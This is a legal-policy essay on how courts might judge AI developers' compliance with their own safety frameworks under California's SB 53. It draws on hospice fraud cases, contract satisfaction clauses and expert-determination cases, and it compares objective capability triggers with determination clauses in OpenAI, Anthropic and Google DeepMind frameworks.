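The rules on mixed questions govern how much one tribunal defers to another. A developer accused of breaking its framework is a defendant, and a trial court normally makes its own initial decision about whether a defendant complied with the law. When a driver contests a speeding ticket, for example, the judge will consider any estimate she gives of her speed, but nobody expects him to accept it just because it isn't clearly wrong.

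Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because the judges heard both sides, had nothing to gain from the result and have the job of deciding the case. None of this is true of a developer's safety staff. They may understand the model better than any judge, but they work for the company that loses money if they conclude that a release must wait. Courts also defer to some expert agencies, but a legislature has usually given those agencies the power to decide.

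The judge can still give weight to the developer's risk judgment by reading its analysis as she would any expert's and accepting it if the reasons persuade her. But suppose she hears all the evidence and concludes that the model probably could help an undergraduate make a weapon. She has already given the developer's opinion the weight she thinks it deserves, so the developer can win on that point only if a legal rule allows the developer to be wrong.

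### The good-faith exemption in SB 53

Section 22757.12(e) of the California statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It exempts statements that are both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Sincerity alone therefore doesn't protect a developer, and the court decides what was reasonable.

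The exemption opens with the words "This subdivision does not apply", and the adherence duty is in a different subdivision, (a). If a developer tests a model carefully, honestly but wrongly concludes that it is below a threshold, releases it without the required filters and announces that it has followed its framework, the announcement is exempt, but on a literal reading the release still violates the adherence duty.

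The legislature probably intended this. The penalty section lists four kinds of violation in one sentence: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the framework. An exemption placed there would have covered all four. The legislature also wrote safe harbors elsewhere in the act. For example, a developer that includes its transparency report in a system card "shall be deemed in compliance" with the reporting rule. When a legislature includes an exception in one provision and omits it from another, courts usually presume that it did so deliberately. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports the same reading if the act's purpose is to make developers keep their promises.

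The bill's history gives this reading some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports that the final amendments added the exemption as a limit on the ban on false statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers were thus softening the bill when they wrote the exemption, yet they did not apply it to the adherence duty. In July, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had told colleagues that developers would define their own protocols and "then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists failure to comply with a framework as a ground for a penalty, without mentioning knowledge or carelessness.

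Some passages in the same documents could help a developer. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses described a "narrower, transparency-focused approach" that does not dictate safety standards, and quoted the sponsors' statement that the bill "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using". Another analysis published by the California Legislature called the approach "extremely light-touch". Those descriptions fit poorly with penalizing a company for a scientific error it made despite taking care. The California Legislature also wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", a phrase from negligence law, under which a person who took proper care is not at fault even if harm results.

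Lawmakers may also have limited the exemption to statements without meaning to deny protection to honest mistakes in applying a framework. A ban on false statements restricts speech, and a developer that risked a fine for every honest error would publish as little as it could. Lawmakers who wanted more disclosure therefore had a special reason to protect honest statements. They may not have addressed mistakes in applying a framework because nobody asked them to.

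The developer's best practical argument is that strict liability would strengthen the incentive the law already gives developers to write vague frameworks. A company that promises to restrict any model able to complete half of a defined set of tasks can break that promise through bad luck in sampling, while a competitor that promises only "appropriate" measures could hardly break its promise that way. The Attorney General can answer that the act sets no minimum penalty, so a court could impose a token fine for a harmless mistake. But the developer would still have a public finding of breach against it, and a court might measure the "severity" of a violation by the danger the developer caused rather than by how blameworthy it was.

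On balance, the text and the history favor the literal reading. But none of these analyses discusses an honest error about what a model can do, so a judge who adopted that reading would be deciding a question that legislators may never have considered. Even if she rejected a general good-faith defense, the developer could still rely on the terms of its promise. A company that promised only to "assess" a risk keeps that promise by assessing it honestly and carefully, and some provisions go further by making compliance depend on a named person's decision.

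### The burden of proof

Under California's Evidence Code, a party normally must prove that the facts its claim depends on are more likely than not true. The California Legislature set special burdens in SB 53 for whistleblower lawsuits. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. The legislature set no special burden for penalty lawsuits, so the Attorney General presumably has the ordinary one.

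This helps the developer only when the evidence is evenly balanced or favors the developer. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, the state has proved that fact, however sensible the developer's contrary view was.

The burden also depends on what the framework requires. The invented framework restricts a model if it "can complete half of Class C tasks". If the judge starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the probability that the model's true rate is at least half is about 27% after 18 successes in 40 tasks and about 83% after 23.

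| What the framework requires | What the Attorney General must prove | 18 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the model can complete half | The model probably can | Not proved (27%) | Proved (83%) |
| Act unless tests rule out half | The tests did not rule it out | Proved | Proved |
| Act only if tests establish half | The tests established it | Not proved | Not proved |

Developers may overlook the middle row. A company that promised to act under uncertainty can't defend itself by arguing that the state hasn't proved the model dangerous. The state only has to prove that the uncertainty existed, and the company's own test report may be enough to prove it.

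The burden may protect developers more in practice than the arithmetic suggests, because they hold the models, the logs and most of the experts. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants for its work under the act, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. A large developer could spend that much defending one case. The Evidence Code gives the state some help because it directs courts to distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. That rule would apply to a developer that relied on a summary when it had the full logs.

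### Fair notice

Constitutional due process prevents the government from punishing people under rules that gave them no fair warning. A federal appeals court applied this principle in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), after the Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $25,000 for how it disposed of a toxic chemical. The court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation but canceled the fine because the company could not reasonably have anticipated that reading.

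A developer would have trouble using this defense, because it wrote the framework. General Electric had to guess what a regulator meant, whereas OpenAI could have clarified its item on misalignment safeguards at any time before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In California, if other methods of interpretation leave a contract's wording uncertain, courts read it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A judge might well find the comparison persuasive, even though a framework is not a contract.

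A developer's defense that it lacked notice is stronger when a court adds a rule that the developer's framework does not contain. Suppose a framework doesn't say how to treat inconclusive results, and a judge holds that the developer had to restrict every model it could not clear. The developer can fairly say that nobody had warned it of that rule. The judge could then apply the rule to future releases without penalizing the past one. A critic would reply that the developer left the gap in its own framework and could have filled it.

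A developer has fair notice of a clearly worded threshold even if it can't tell whether its model has crossed it, just as a driver with a broken speedometer still knows the speed limit.

### Hospice doctors and the False Claims Act

In cases under the federal False Claims Act, courts have had to decide when a professional's honest judgment breaks the law. The act imposes triple damages on anyone who knowingly submits a false payment claim to the federal government, and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Much of this litigation concerns Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, where the company that benefits from a medical judgment often employs the person who makes it.

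Hospice care relieves a patient's symptoms without trying to cure the illness. Medicare pays for it if doctors certify that the patient is terminally ill, meaning that the patient has a life expectancy of six months or less. AseraCare ran about 60 hospices and received roughly 95% of its revenue from Medicare. Three former employees alleged that it was billing for patients who were not terminally ill, and the government took over the case.

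The government identified about 2,180 patients whom AseraCare had kept in hospice care for at least a year and sampled 223 of them. Its expert, Dr. Solomon Liao, read their records and concluded that 123 had not been eligible. AseraCare's experts read the same records and disagreed. One patient, Elsin K., had severe recurring infections after a joint replacement. Liao saw a fairly stable chronic illness, while the company's expert saw steady decline and increasing pain. After an eight-week trial on whether the claims were false, the jury sided with the government on 104 of the 123 patients.

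The trial judge then decided that she had given the jury the wrong legal test, and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit agreed. In *United States v. Aseracare, Inc.*, Judge Julie Carnes (2019) wrote that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors does not by itself make a certification false. The government had to prove an "objective falsehood". It could do so by showing that the certifying doctor never looked at the records, did not believe the patient was dying, relied on information he knew or had reason to know was wrong, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable doctor could have reached.

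Carnes based this on the Medicare statute, which makes eligibility depend on the physician's "clinical judgment". The agency that runs Medicare had acknowledged that "Predicting life expectancy is not an exact science" and had deleted the word "criteria" from a draft regulation to avoid suggesting that doctors had to meet fixed benchmarks. The trial evidence also showed how unstable such judgments can be, since Liao changed his mind about some of the patients during the case and testified that both his earlier and his later opinions were accurate to a reasonable degree of certainty.

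The government objected that careless hospices would escape liability whenever they could defend a certification afterwards. Carnes conceded that this "may well be" so, but thought writing stricter criteria was up to Congress or the agency. She also sent the case back because the trial judge had ignored evidence that AseraCare's staff kept information from doctors. One former manager said she usually just gave the doctor a stack of papers to sign.

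Six months later, the Third Circuit appeals court rejected the requirement of an objective falsehood. Four former employees had sued Care Alternatives, a New Jersey hospice company. Their expert examined the records of 47 patients and found that they did not support 35% of the certifications, but the company's expert disagreed. The trial judge dismissed the case as a mere difference of opinion. Judge Joseph Greenaway (2020), in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives*, held that it should go to a jury.

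Greenaway gave two main reasons. The first was that a claim is false if it fails to meet the government's conditions for payment. One condition is that the records support the prognosis, so another doctor's opinion about the records is relevant evidence. The second was that the lower court had confused falsity with scienter, the separate requirement that the defendant acted knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. On this view, an honest doctor whose judgment a jury rejects has made a false claim but is not liable without scienter.

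The two decisions are easier to reconcile on their facts than in their reasoning. Liao never said that any reasonable doctor would have agreed with him about AseraCare's patients, but the expert against Care Alternatives did testify to that about its patients. That testimony might have been enough for the Eleventh Circuit too, although Greenaway did not rely on it.

### Measuring a blocked artery

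Unlike a hospice doctor's prognosis, the judgment at issue in *United States v. Paulus* (2018) was about a patient's present condition. Dr. Richard Paulus, a Kentucky cardiologist, billed Medicare more than any other doctor in the country for angiograms, X-rays that show how far an artery has narrowed. If an angiogram shows a blockage of at least 70%, accepted practice allows a doctor to insert a stent, a small mesh tube, without further tests. Prosecutors alleged that Paulus recorded blockages of 70% or more when he saw much smaller ones, so that he could bill for stents his patients didn't need.

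A jury convicted Paulus of fraud and of making false statements. The trial judge overturned the verdict on the ground that reading an angiogram is a matter of opinion, which nobody can prove true or false. There was some support for this, since even the government's experts accepted that two cardiologists' readings commonly differ by 10 to 20 percentage points. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reinstated the conviction. It reasoned that an artery is blocked to some definite extent, however hard that is to measure, and that a jury could decide whether Paulus had lied about what he saw or had merely misread the images, which would not be a crime.

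Paulus later learned that his hospital had audited his work and found a misdiagnosis rate of 7%, whereas government experts had testified to nearly 50%, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Twisted Path to New Trial for Dr. Paulus*. The trial judge had ordered the parties not to tell him about the audit. In 2020 the same appeals panel ordered a new trial solely because the audit had been withheld from him, so it left in place its earlier view that a blockage is a fact. The jury at the second trial, in 2023, acquitted him on one charge, and prosecutors dropped the others, according to his lawyers' statement in PR Newswire's *Federal Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kentucky Cardiologist* (2024). The lawyers said prosecutors had relied on a small number of procedures that were not a statistically valid sample.

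The gap between 7% and 50% should caution anyone who tests an AI model to prove a breach. A state expert who picked the 40 tasks on which a model did best would show little about how it performs on the whole class of tasks.

### Later rulings

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, joined the Third within weeks, in *Winter v. Gardens Regional Hospital*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), an advocacy group that wants courts to require objective proof, treated both decisions as rejections of AseraCare. The law firm Dinsmore's *Two Circuits Hold the FCA Does Not Require “Objective Falsity,” Creating Confusion* (2020) describes the Ninth Circuit's ruling as much milder, because it mainly rejected a label other courts had used. Neither ruling would bind a California court interpreting SB 53, because SB 53 is a state law.

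The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Druding decision, and the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) predicted that later disputes would center on scienter. The Court addressed scienter in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about the drug prices pharmacies reported to the government. It held unanimously that scienter depends on what the defendant believed at the time. If a company believed it was breaking the rules, a reasonable reading of them that its lawyers came up with later is no defense.

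The disagreement about falsity appears unresolved. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Heightened Standards and Procedural Bars*, a law firm's survey of federal appeals rulings from 2025, reports no decision that settles it. Wilson, in *“Objective Falsity” in Healthcare Fraud and Abuse*, urges the Supreme Court to adopt the Eleventh Circuit's test, but thinks the courts agree more than they seem to about whether a medical opinion can be false.

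### Applying the medical cases to AI models

AseraCare does not support deferring to a developer's reading of its own framework. Carnes distinguished an earlier case about a clinic that billed for services "incident to the service of a physician" when no physician was in the building. The clinic argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that having a doctor reachable by pager was enough. She explained that an ambiguous phrase has only one correct reading, even if people can reasonably disagree about it, whereas a clinical judgment may not have one correct answer. By that reasoning, whether the framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex even if the model lacked long-range autonomy has one correct answer, regardless of whether OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading.

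Her reasoning could help OpenAI on whether the model had long-range autonomy, but the statutes differ. Congress conditioned payment on a doctor's judgment, whereas the California Legislature required developers to comply with their frameworks and reserved no scientific question for them. A court could therefore apply AseraCare to a framework that makes the developer's own judgment the test, but would have less reason to do so if the framework simply requires safeguards when a model "can" do something.

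Deference also depends heavily on what kind of question the developer judged. The share of Class C tasks a model can complete with specified tools resembles the blockage in an artery, because it has a definite value that tests can approximate. Whether a model could enable an undergraduate to make a weapon is more like a prognosis, because it requires predicting what a person would do with the model's help. This judgment is harder to check than a prognosis, since a hospice can count how many of its patients die within six months, but nobody can safely test whether the model would enable someone to make a weapon.

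SB 53's adherence duty has no scienter requirement, which makes it risky for a California court to follow Druding. Greenaway was willing to let juries choose between experts partly because honest hospices would still have a defense. He quoted the Supreme Court's view that strict rules on scienter and materiality can address "concerns about fair notice and open-ended liability". If a California court adopted only Druding's idea that expert disagreement can prove a violation, it could penalize an honest developer whenever the state's expert was slightly more persuasive. The court could avoid this by giving the developer some latitude in deciding what counts as compliance, as the Eleventh Circuit did for doctors. It could also read a fault requirement into the act, but it would have trouble finding support for that in the text.

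If the court preferred the Eleventh Circuit's approach, it would have to decide who counts as a reasonable professional. Doctors have licenses, published guidelines and thousands of colleagues who make similar judgments. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few people outside them have tested one thoroughly. A court that compared a developer only with its competitors might approve a careless judgment because the whole industry was careless. It could reduce that danger by including government testers and independent evaluators in the comparison.

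The Eleventh Circuit's list of ways to discredit a judgment transfers more easily, because most of them depend on historical facts. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, it therefore matters legally what the Safety Advisory Group saw and when. The Attorney General could also ask whether any member privately believed the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and whether the group relied on a test it knew to be unsuitable. If the group never considered autonomy before the model went into wide internal use, there would have been no risk judgment at that time for a court to defer to.

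The state would need direct evidence that a safety committee's members had not exercised any judgment. In a 2025 case that Arnall Golden Gregory describes, a whistleblower alleged that doctors at a rehabilitation hospital had simply approved the choices of its sales staff. The Fifth Circuit found the allegation speculative because it rested on timing alone. A safety committee's quick decision would likewise look suspicious, but the Attorney General would need messages, minutes or witnesses to prove the claim.

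## Provisions that leave a decision to someone's judgment

A developer that wants latitude for its risk judgments doesn't have to wait for a court to grant it, because it can write the latitude into its framework. Compare two versions of the invented rule about simulated break-ins:

- "If a model can complete half of Class C tasks, we will restrict it to vetted customers."
- "If our safety committee determines that a model can complete half of Class C tasks, we will restrict it to vetted customers."

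An objective trigger is a provision that applies when something is true of the model, whatever the developer believes, while a determination clause applies when a named person or body decides that something is true.

Suppose the committee studies the results carefully, honestly concludes that the model can complete 45% of the tasks, and lets the company release it to everyone. Better tests later show that the true figure was 55%. The company broke its framework on the day of the release under the objective trigger, but not under the determination clause, because the committee never made the finding that would have required the restriction.

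A court would probably not let a developer avoid its duties under a determination clause by never making the determination, although the clause, read literally, allows this. Contract law generally stops a party from relying on the absence of an event that the party itself prevented, and developers usually make a separate promise to carry out the inquiry. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, commits the company to evaluating models before it deploys them. A developer can therefore breach a determination clause by failing to decide, or by deciding dishonestly or irrationally, but not simply by being wrong.

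One advantage of determination clauses for the state is that, once a company has announced a determination, the Attorney General needs only the announcement to prove that the clause was triggered. With an objective trigger, the Attorney General has to prove what the model can do.

### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated AI research that depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic wrote the threshold as a determination clause, which says "We will consider this threshold to be met if we determine that" one of two conditions holds. The company announced a determination about this threshold on November 10, 2026, in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

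Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

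The threshold may have been close for months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

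If this had been an objective trigger in a binding framework, a court might have had to decide whether the duty began in July by choosing between 1.97 and 2. Under the clause Anthropic wrote, the threshold had no effect until the company decided whether it had been met, which could have been almost four months later.

The determination also affects how much outsiders can see. Anthropic promises a full external review of any risk report that is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that "we conclude" crosses this same threshold. But Anthropic has now determined that it met the threshold through its pace of progress, while saying that its newest released model did not meet it. It is unclear whether any model then counts as highly capable, and measuring the pace of progress would not settle this because it depends on what the policy means.

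### The wording of three frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's SB 53 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current in December 2026. That policy is not Anthropic's SB 53 document, but it shows how the company drafts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
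|---|---|---|---|
| **A trigger** | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | "if we determine that" AI could replace all the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated progress | The model gives attackers help "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| **Who decides** | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
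| **On what evidence** | Tests with marks set in advance, expert testing and a "holistic judgment" | Tests, expert assessments, and observed or expected progress | Early-warning tests and further assessment of the risk |
| **What happens in doubt** | "Appropriate safety margins", with no fixed rule | No general rule, though some thresholds require only that a danger be plausible | Alert levels set below the threshold prompt a closer look |

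OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the ability itself, as in an objective trigger, but each company also has a process in which its own people decide whether a model has that ability. This process might only be how the company finds out whether a model has crossed the threshold, in which case the company can get the answer wrong. Or the company's decision might itself be what counts as crossing the threshold.

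The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained the difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with an example from sport. A scorer's ruling may be final, but the scorer is still trying to apply a scoring rule and can apply it wrongly. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which there is no scoring rule and the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

OpenAI's advisory group looks more like a scorer applying a rule than one whose decision settles the score. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework promises to begin some safeguards work before a formal determination, which suggests that a model can cross a threshold before the group decides that it has. However, OpenAI also describes the group as determining that a model has crossed a threshold and "therefore" recommending safeguards, which ties the safeguards to the group's decision.

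The newer framework is harder to classify because OpenAI did not attach a particular safeguard to each tier. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels", unless further measures sufficiently reduce them. Although this is worded as an objective trigger, in practice it works much like a determination clause, because OpenAI gives no measure of acceptable risk and its own staff decide whether to accept the risk.

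Anthropic used both forms in one document. Its threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training, and doesn't make this depend on anyone's determination. A judge could infer that the company knew how to reserve a decision for itself and chose not to here. Anthropic might reply that its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which would cover every threshold. That reply seems weak, because a company has to put somebody in charge of interpreting its policy, and giving an employee that job doesn't make clear to outsiders that the employee's interpretation is conclusive.

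The two forms are easy to mix, as Anthropic's rule on redactions shows. The rule first sets an objective standard: a report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important". In the next sentence, Anthropic says it will treat a report as significantly redacted if the Officer, the chief executive, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. If all four honestly judged that a report was not significantly redacted, and every outside researcher disagreed, a lawyer could argue for either conclusion.

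Developers can also write triggers that leave very little to judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes xAI's framework, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical risks. Anyone with the list of queries could check whether a model meets this threshold. However, the threshold measures how often the model refuses, so a model that meets it may still be capable of answering every query.

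### Satisfaction clauses in California

Contract lawyers have long dealt with promises that depend on one side's opinion. The leading California case is *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). Mattei was planning a shopping center and agreed to buy the neighboring land for $57,500, on condition that his broker obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The landowner changed her mind and argued that she had never been bound, because Mattei could have backed out at any time by declaring himself dissatisfied.

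The California Supreme Court ruled for Mattei. The law required him to judge the leases in good faith, so he could not reject them on a whim, and that made his promise a real one. The court also distinguished two kinds of satisfaction clause. If the clause concerns commercial quality, "operative fitness" or mechanical utility, such as a boiler that must heat a building to the owner's satisfaction, the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns "fancy, taste, or judgment", such as a portrait that must please the sitter, honest dissatisfaction is enough.

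The leases were a harder case, since renting out a shop is not a matter of taste. The court still treated them as a matter of judgment, because too many factors affect whether a lease is satisfactory for a reasonable-person test to work.

### Whether a dangerous capability is a matter of fitness or judgment

A model's dangerous ability looks at first like a matter of operative fitness, because it concerns what a machine can do. That description fits the share of Class C tasks a model can complete, so a court applying the Mattei rules to a determination about that share should ask what a reasonable developer would have concluded.

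The reasonable-person test suits other thresholds less well. To decide whether a model could enable an undergraduate to make a weapon, a committee has to weigh test scores, virologists' opinions and guesses about the undergraduate's patience and skill. This is more like judging whether a lease is satisfactory than testing whether a boiler works. Under the court's reasoning in Mattei, the number and variety of these factors would favor the good-faith test, under which an honest committee keeps its promise even if it reasons poorly.

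A developer's incentives are a good reason to resist that conclusion. Mattei would have lost his own money if he had approved bad leases, so he had a strong incentive to judge them well, and the court could safely ask only whether he was honest. A developer that wrongly clears a model puts other people at risk and gains an earlier release. Requiring honesty protects much less against mistakes that benefit the person making them, because people can sincerely believe what suits them.

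American contract law also leans toward the stricter test. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, prefers a reasonable-person standard whenever it is "practicable" to apply one. Whether one is practicable for AI models depends on how far developers and outside testers come to share methods, which may differ by subject. Security specialists already agree about much of what makes a network hard to attack, but far fewer people have measured how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory.

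None of these contract rules applies directly to a safety framework. A party to a contract can agree to let the other party decide something and bargain for a lower price in return, but the people a framework protects made no such agreement. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the rules it writes, and that duty means little if the developer's honest opinion always satisfies it. That weakens any argument by the developer that the legislature agreed on those people's behalf when it let companies write their own rules.

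### Rationality review

*Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), decided by the UK Supreme Court, offers a test that is stricter than honesty but less strict than reasonableness. Renford Braganza, chief engineer on an oil tanker, disappeared from the ship in the North Atlantic in 2009. His contract provided a payment to his family if he died in service, unless "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers" his death resulted from his own willful act. BP held an inquiry, formed the opinion that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow.

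BP's power was unusual because it was a power to decide a fact, rather than something like the size of a bonus. The company had to decide what had happened on a ship at night, when nobody had seen anything, and its answer determined whether it owed money. Lady Hale recognized that a party with such a power has a conflict of interest. She held that BP's decision had to be rational in two respects: BP had to consider the relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, and it could not reach a result that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached. A court would not simply replace BP's opinion with its own.

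BP lost by three votes to two. Its inquiry had found several possible signs of suicide, but the majority thought suicide was so improbable to begin with that BP needed cogent evidence before concluding it had happened, and BP had not approached the question that way. The dissenting justices thought BP had inquired carefully and reached an opinion that was open to it. So judges who agree on the test can still disagree about whether a decision passes it.

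Starting probabilities matter for AI models too, but they often count against the company. If a developer's last model fell just short of a threshold and the new one is better at nearly everything, it is no longer unlikely that the new model has crossed it. A committee that demanded strong proof of danger before believing this would be making something like BP's mistake.

The choice of test affects the result when a committee is honest but careless. For example, the model described earlier completed 18 of 40 Class C tasks in the developer's tests and 23 with a second team's software. The committee might decide that the model can't complete half of the whole class, and a court might later find that it can. The table shows whether the developer would then have breached its framework under each test of a determination clause, and under an objective trigger.

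| What the committee did | Good faith | Rationality | Reasonable person | Objective trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its members privately believed that the model could complete half | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| It overlooked the second team's result | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| It considered both results and preferred its own for a weak but not absurd reason | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
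| It considered both results and preferred its own for a good reason | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

Lady Hale's test in Braganza suits determination clauses in safety frameworks better than a test of good faith alone. Under it, the developer keeps the decision it reserved, but a reviewer can fault a committee that never looked at the most important evidence. The test also resembles the approach of the American court that required a hospice doctor's judgment to be honest, informed and within the range a reasonable doctor could reach. However, Braganza does not bind a California court, and Lady Hale relied partly on an employer's special obligations.

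### Leaving measurement to experts

Businesses can also handle technical disagreements by naming a neutral specialist in advance, which lawyers call expert determination. The expert answers a limited technical question and leaves the rest to the courts, whereas an arbitrator usually resolves the whole dispute, including its legal questions, in place of a judge.

In *ArchKey v. Mona* (2023), the buyer and seller of an electrical contracting company disagreed about adjustments to the price after the sale. Their agreement sent such disputes to an independent accountant. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the accountant was acting as an expert, so the court would decide what the agreement meant and the accountant would then calculate the figures on that basis.

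Settling what a term means before the accountant calculates prevents much wasted work, because two accountants who understand "working capital" differently can both add correctly and still disagree by millions of dollars. The accountant should not settle the meaning while calculating, since training in accounting does not make anyone better at finding out what two companies agreed.

California courts use a similar division in fire insurance. If an owner and an insurer disagree about the amount of a loss, each chooses an appraiser, and an umpire resolves any differences between the appraisers. In *Kacha v. Allstate* (2006), the appraisers put the loss on some items at zero because they concluded that the fire had not caused the damage. A California appeal court set the award aside because the appraisers could decide the amount of a loss, but not its cause or whether the policy covered it.

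Causation is a question of fact, and appraisers who have inspected a burned house may know more about it than a judge. The court still did not let the appraisers decide causation, because the appraisal process gave them authority only over amounts. An expert's authority therefore depends on the assignment as well as on whether the question is legal or technical. A company that asks an outside laboratory how many Class C tasks a model can complete has not authorized the laboratory to decide whether the company must restrict the model.

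### Where meaning and measurement overlap

The division is hardest to maintain when an expert can't measure something without first deciding what it is. In *Safeco v. Sharma* (1984), a California homeowner claimed for the theft of what he described as a matched set of 36 Indian miniature paintings. The appraisers doubted this description and valued the paintings accordingly. The appeal court held that they had exceeded their powers by deciding what the owner had lost as well as what it was worth. Because an appraiser can't price a painting without some view of what it is, the court could only require them to value the set as the owner described it and leave someone else to decide whether the description was true.

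Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the same problem. Calculating a ratio such as METR's figure of 1.97 requires a baseline, and Anthropic defines two. One is the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, which nobody can observe. The other is the fastest extended rate it has observed without such contributions. To use that one, someone has to decide when AI's contribution became "significant", because progress after that date doesn't belong in the baseline. Lowering the baseline by 1.5% would raise 1.97 to 2.

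A judge could ask the expert for several answers, as the court did in Sharma. The expert might report that the ratio is 1.97 if significant contributions began in one year and 2.1 if they began in another, and the judge would then decide which date fits the policy. This works when there are two or three possible meanings, but it works badly for "significantly help", which has no such list. The expert who estimates the help will therefore be tempted to say whether it is significant as well.

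The more serious difficulty with applying these cases to a safety framework is that the accountant and the umpire are neutral. Courts accept their measurements because both sides agreed to the process and neither controls the result. A developer that determines what its own model can do is more like an insurer that appraises its own customer's house. ArchKey and Kacha support separating meaning from measurement, but they don't support accepting the developer's measurement.

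A developer could change this by giving the decision to someone else. A framework might require the company to restrict a model if a named outside laboratory determines that the model can complete half of Class C tasks. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. Anthropic requires that its external reviewers have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their disagreements, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Anthropic has also written that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which comes close to expert determination for the whole industry.

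### The incentive to reserve discretion

A company that expects to be sued is nearly always safer with a determination clause. The clause adds only a few words, and with it the company could be penalized only for a dishonest or irrational judgment, not for one that was merely wrong. A developer whose framework has an objective trigger can get this protection by changing "if the model can" to "if we determine that the model can", an amendment few readers would notice.

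Developers' frameworks were already vague before the adherence duty took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had generally not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

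Companies have reasons besides avoiding liability to leave decisions to judgment. Anthropic says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a company that fixed its tests in 2024 would now be using tests that every model passes. Some of the language also comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote one document for both California and that code, and the model framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code includes a "risk acceptance determination", the step in which a company decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

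SB 53 limits how much a developer can leave to judgment, because a framework must describe the developer's approach to defining and assessing its thresholds. Suppose a framework's only rule is "We will take appropriate measures whenever our leadership concludes that a model is too dangerous." Under the reasoning in Mattei, this is a genuine promise, because the leaders must decide in good faith. But SB 53 also requires a description, and this rule describes no threshold. As in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, nobody can tell before the decision what would count as too dangerous.

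The developer could argue that the statute requires it only to describe its "approach", and that deciding case by case is an approach. That reading would give the words "defining" and "thresholds" almost no effect, a result courts try to avoid when interpreting statutes. It would also defeat the purpose of publication, since the public would learn nothing about which abilities the company considers dangerous. New York's requirement that developers describe each topic "in detail" further weakens the argument.

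The leading companies' published frameworks are well above this minimum. A company can reserve the final decision and still describe a threshold. Anthropic did this for automated research by defining a doubling of progress, giving a numerical example and setting conditions on what must have caused the doubling. OpenAI describes abilities at each of its tiers for cyberattacks. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, but this probably doesn't matter in California, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

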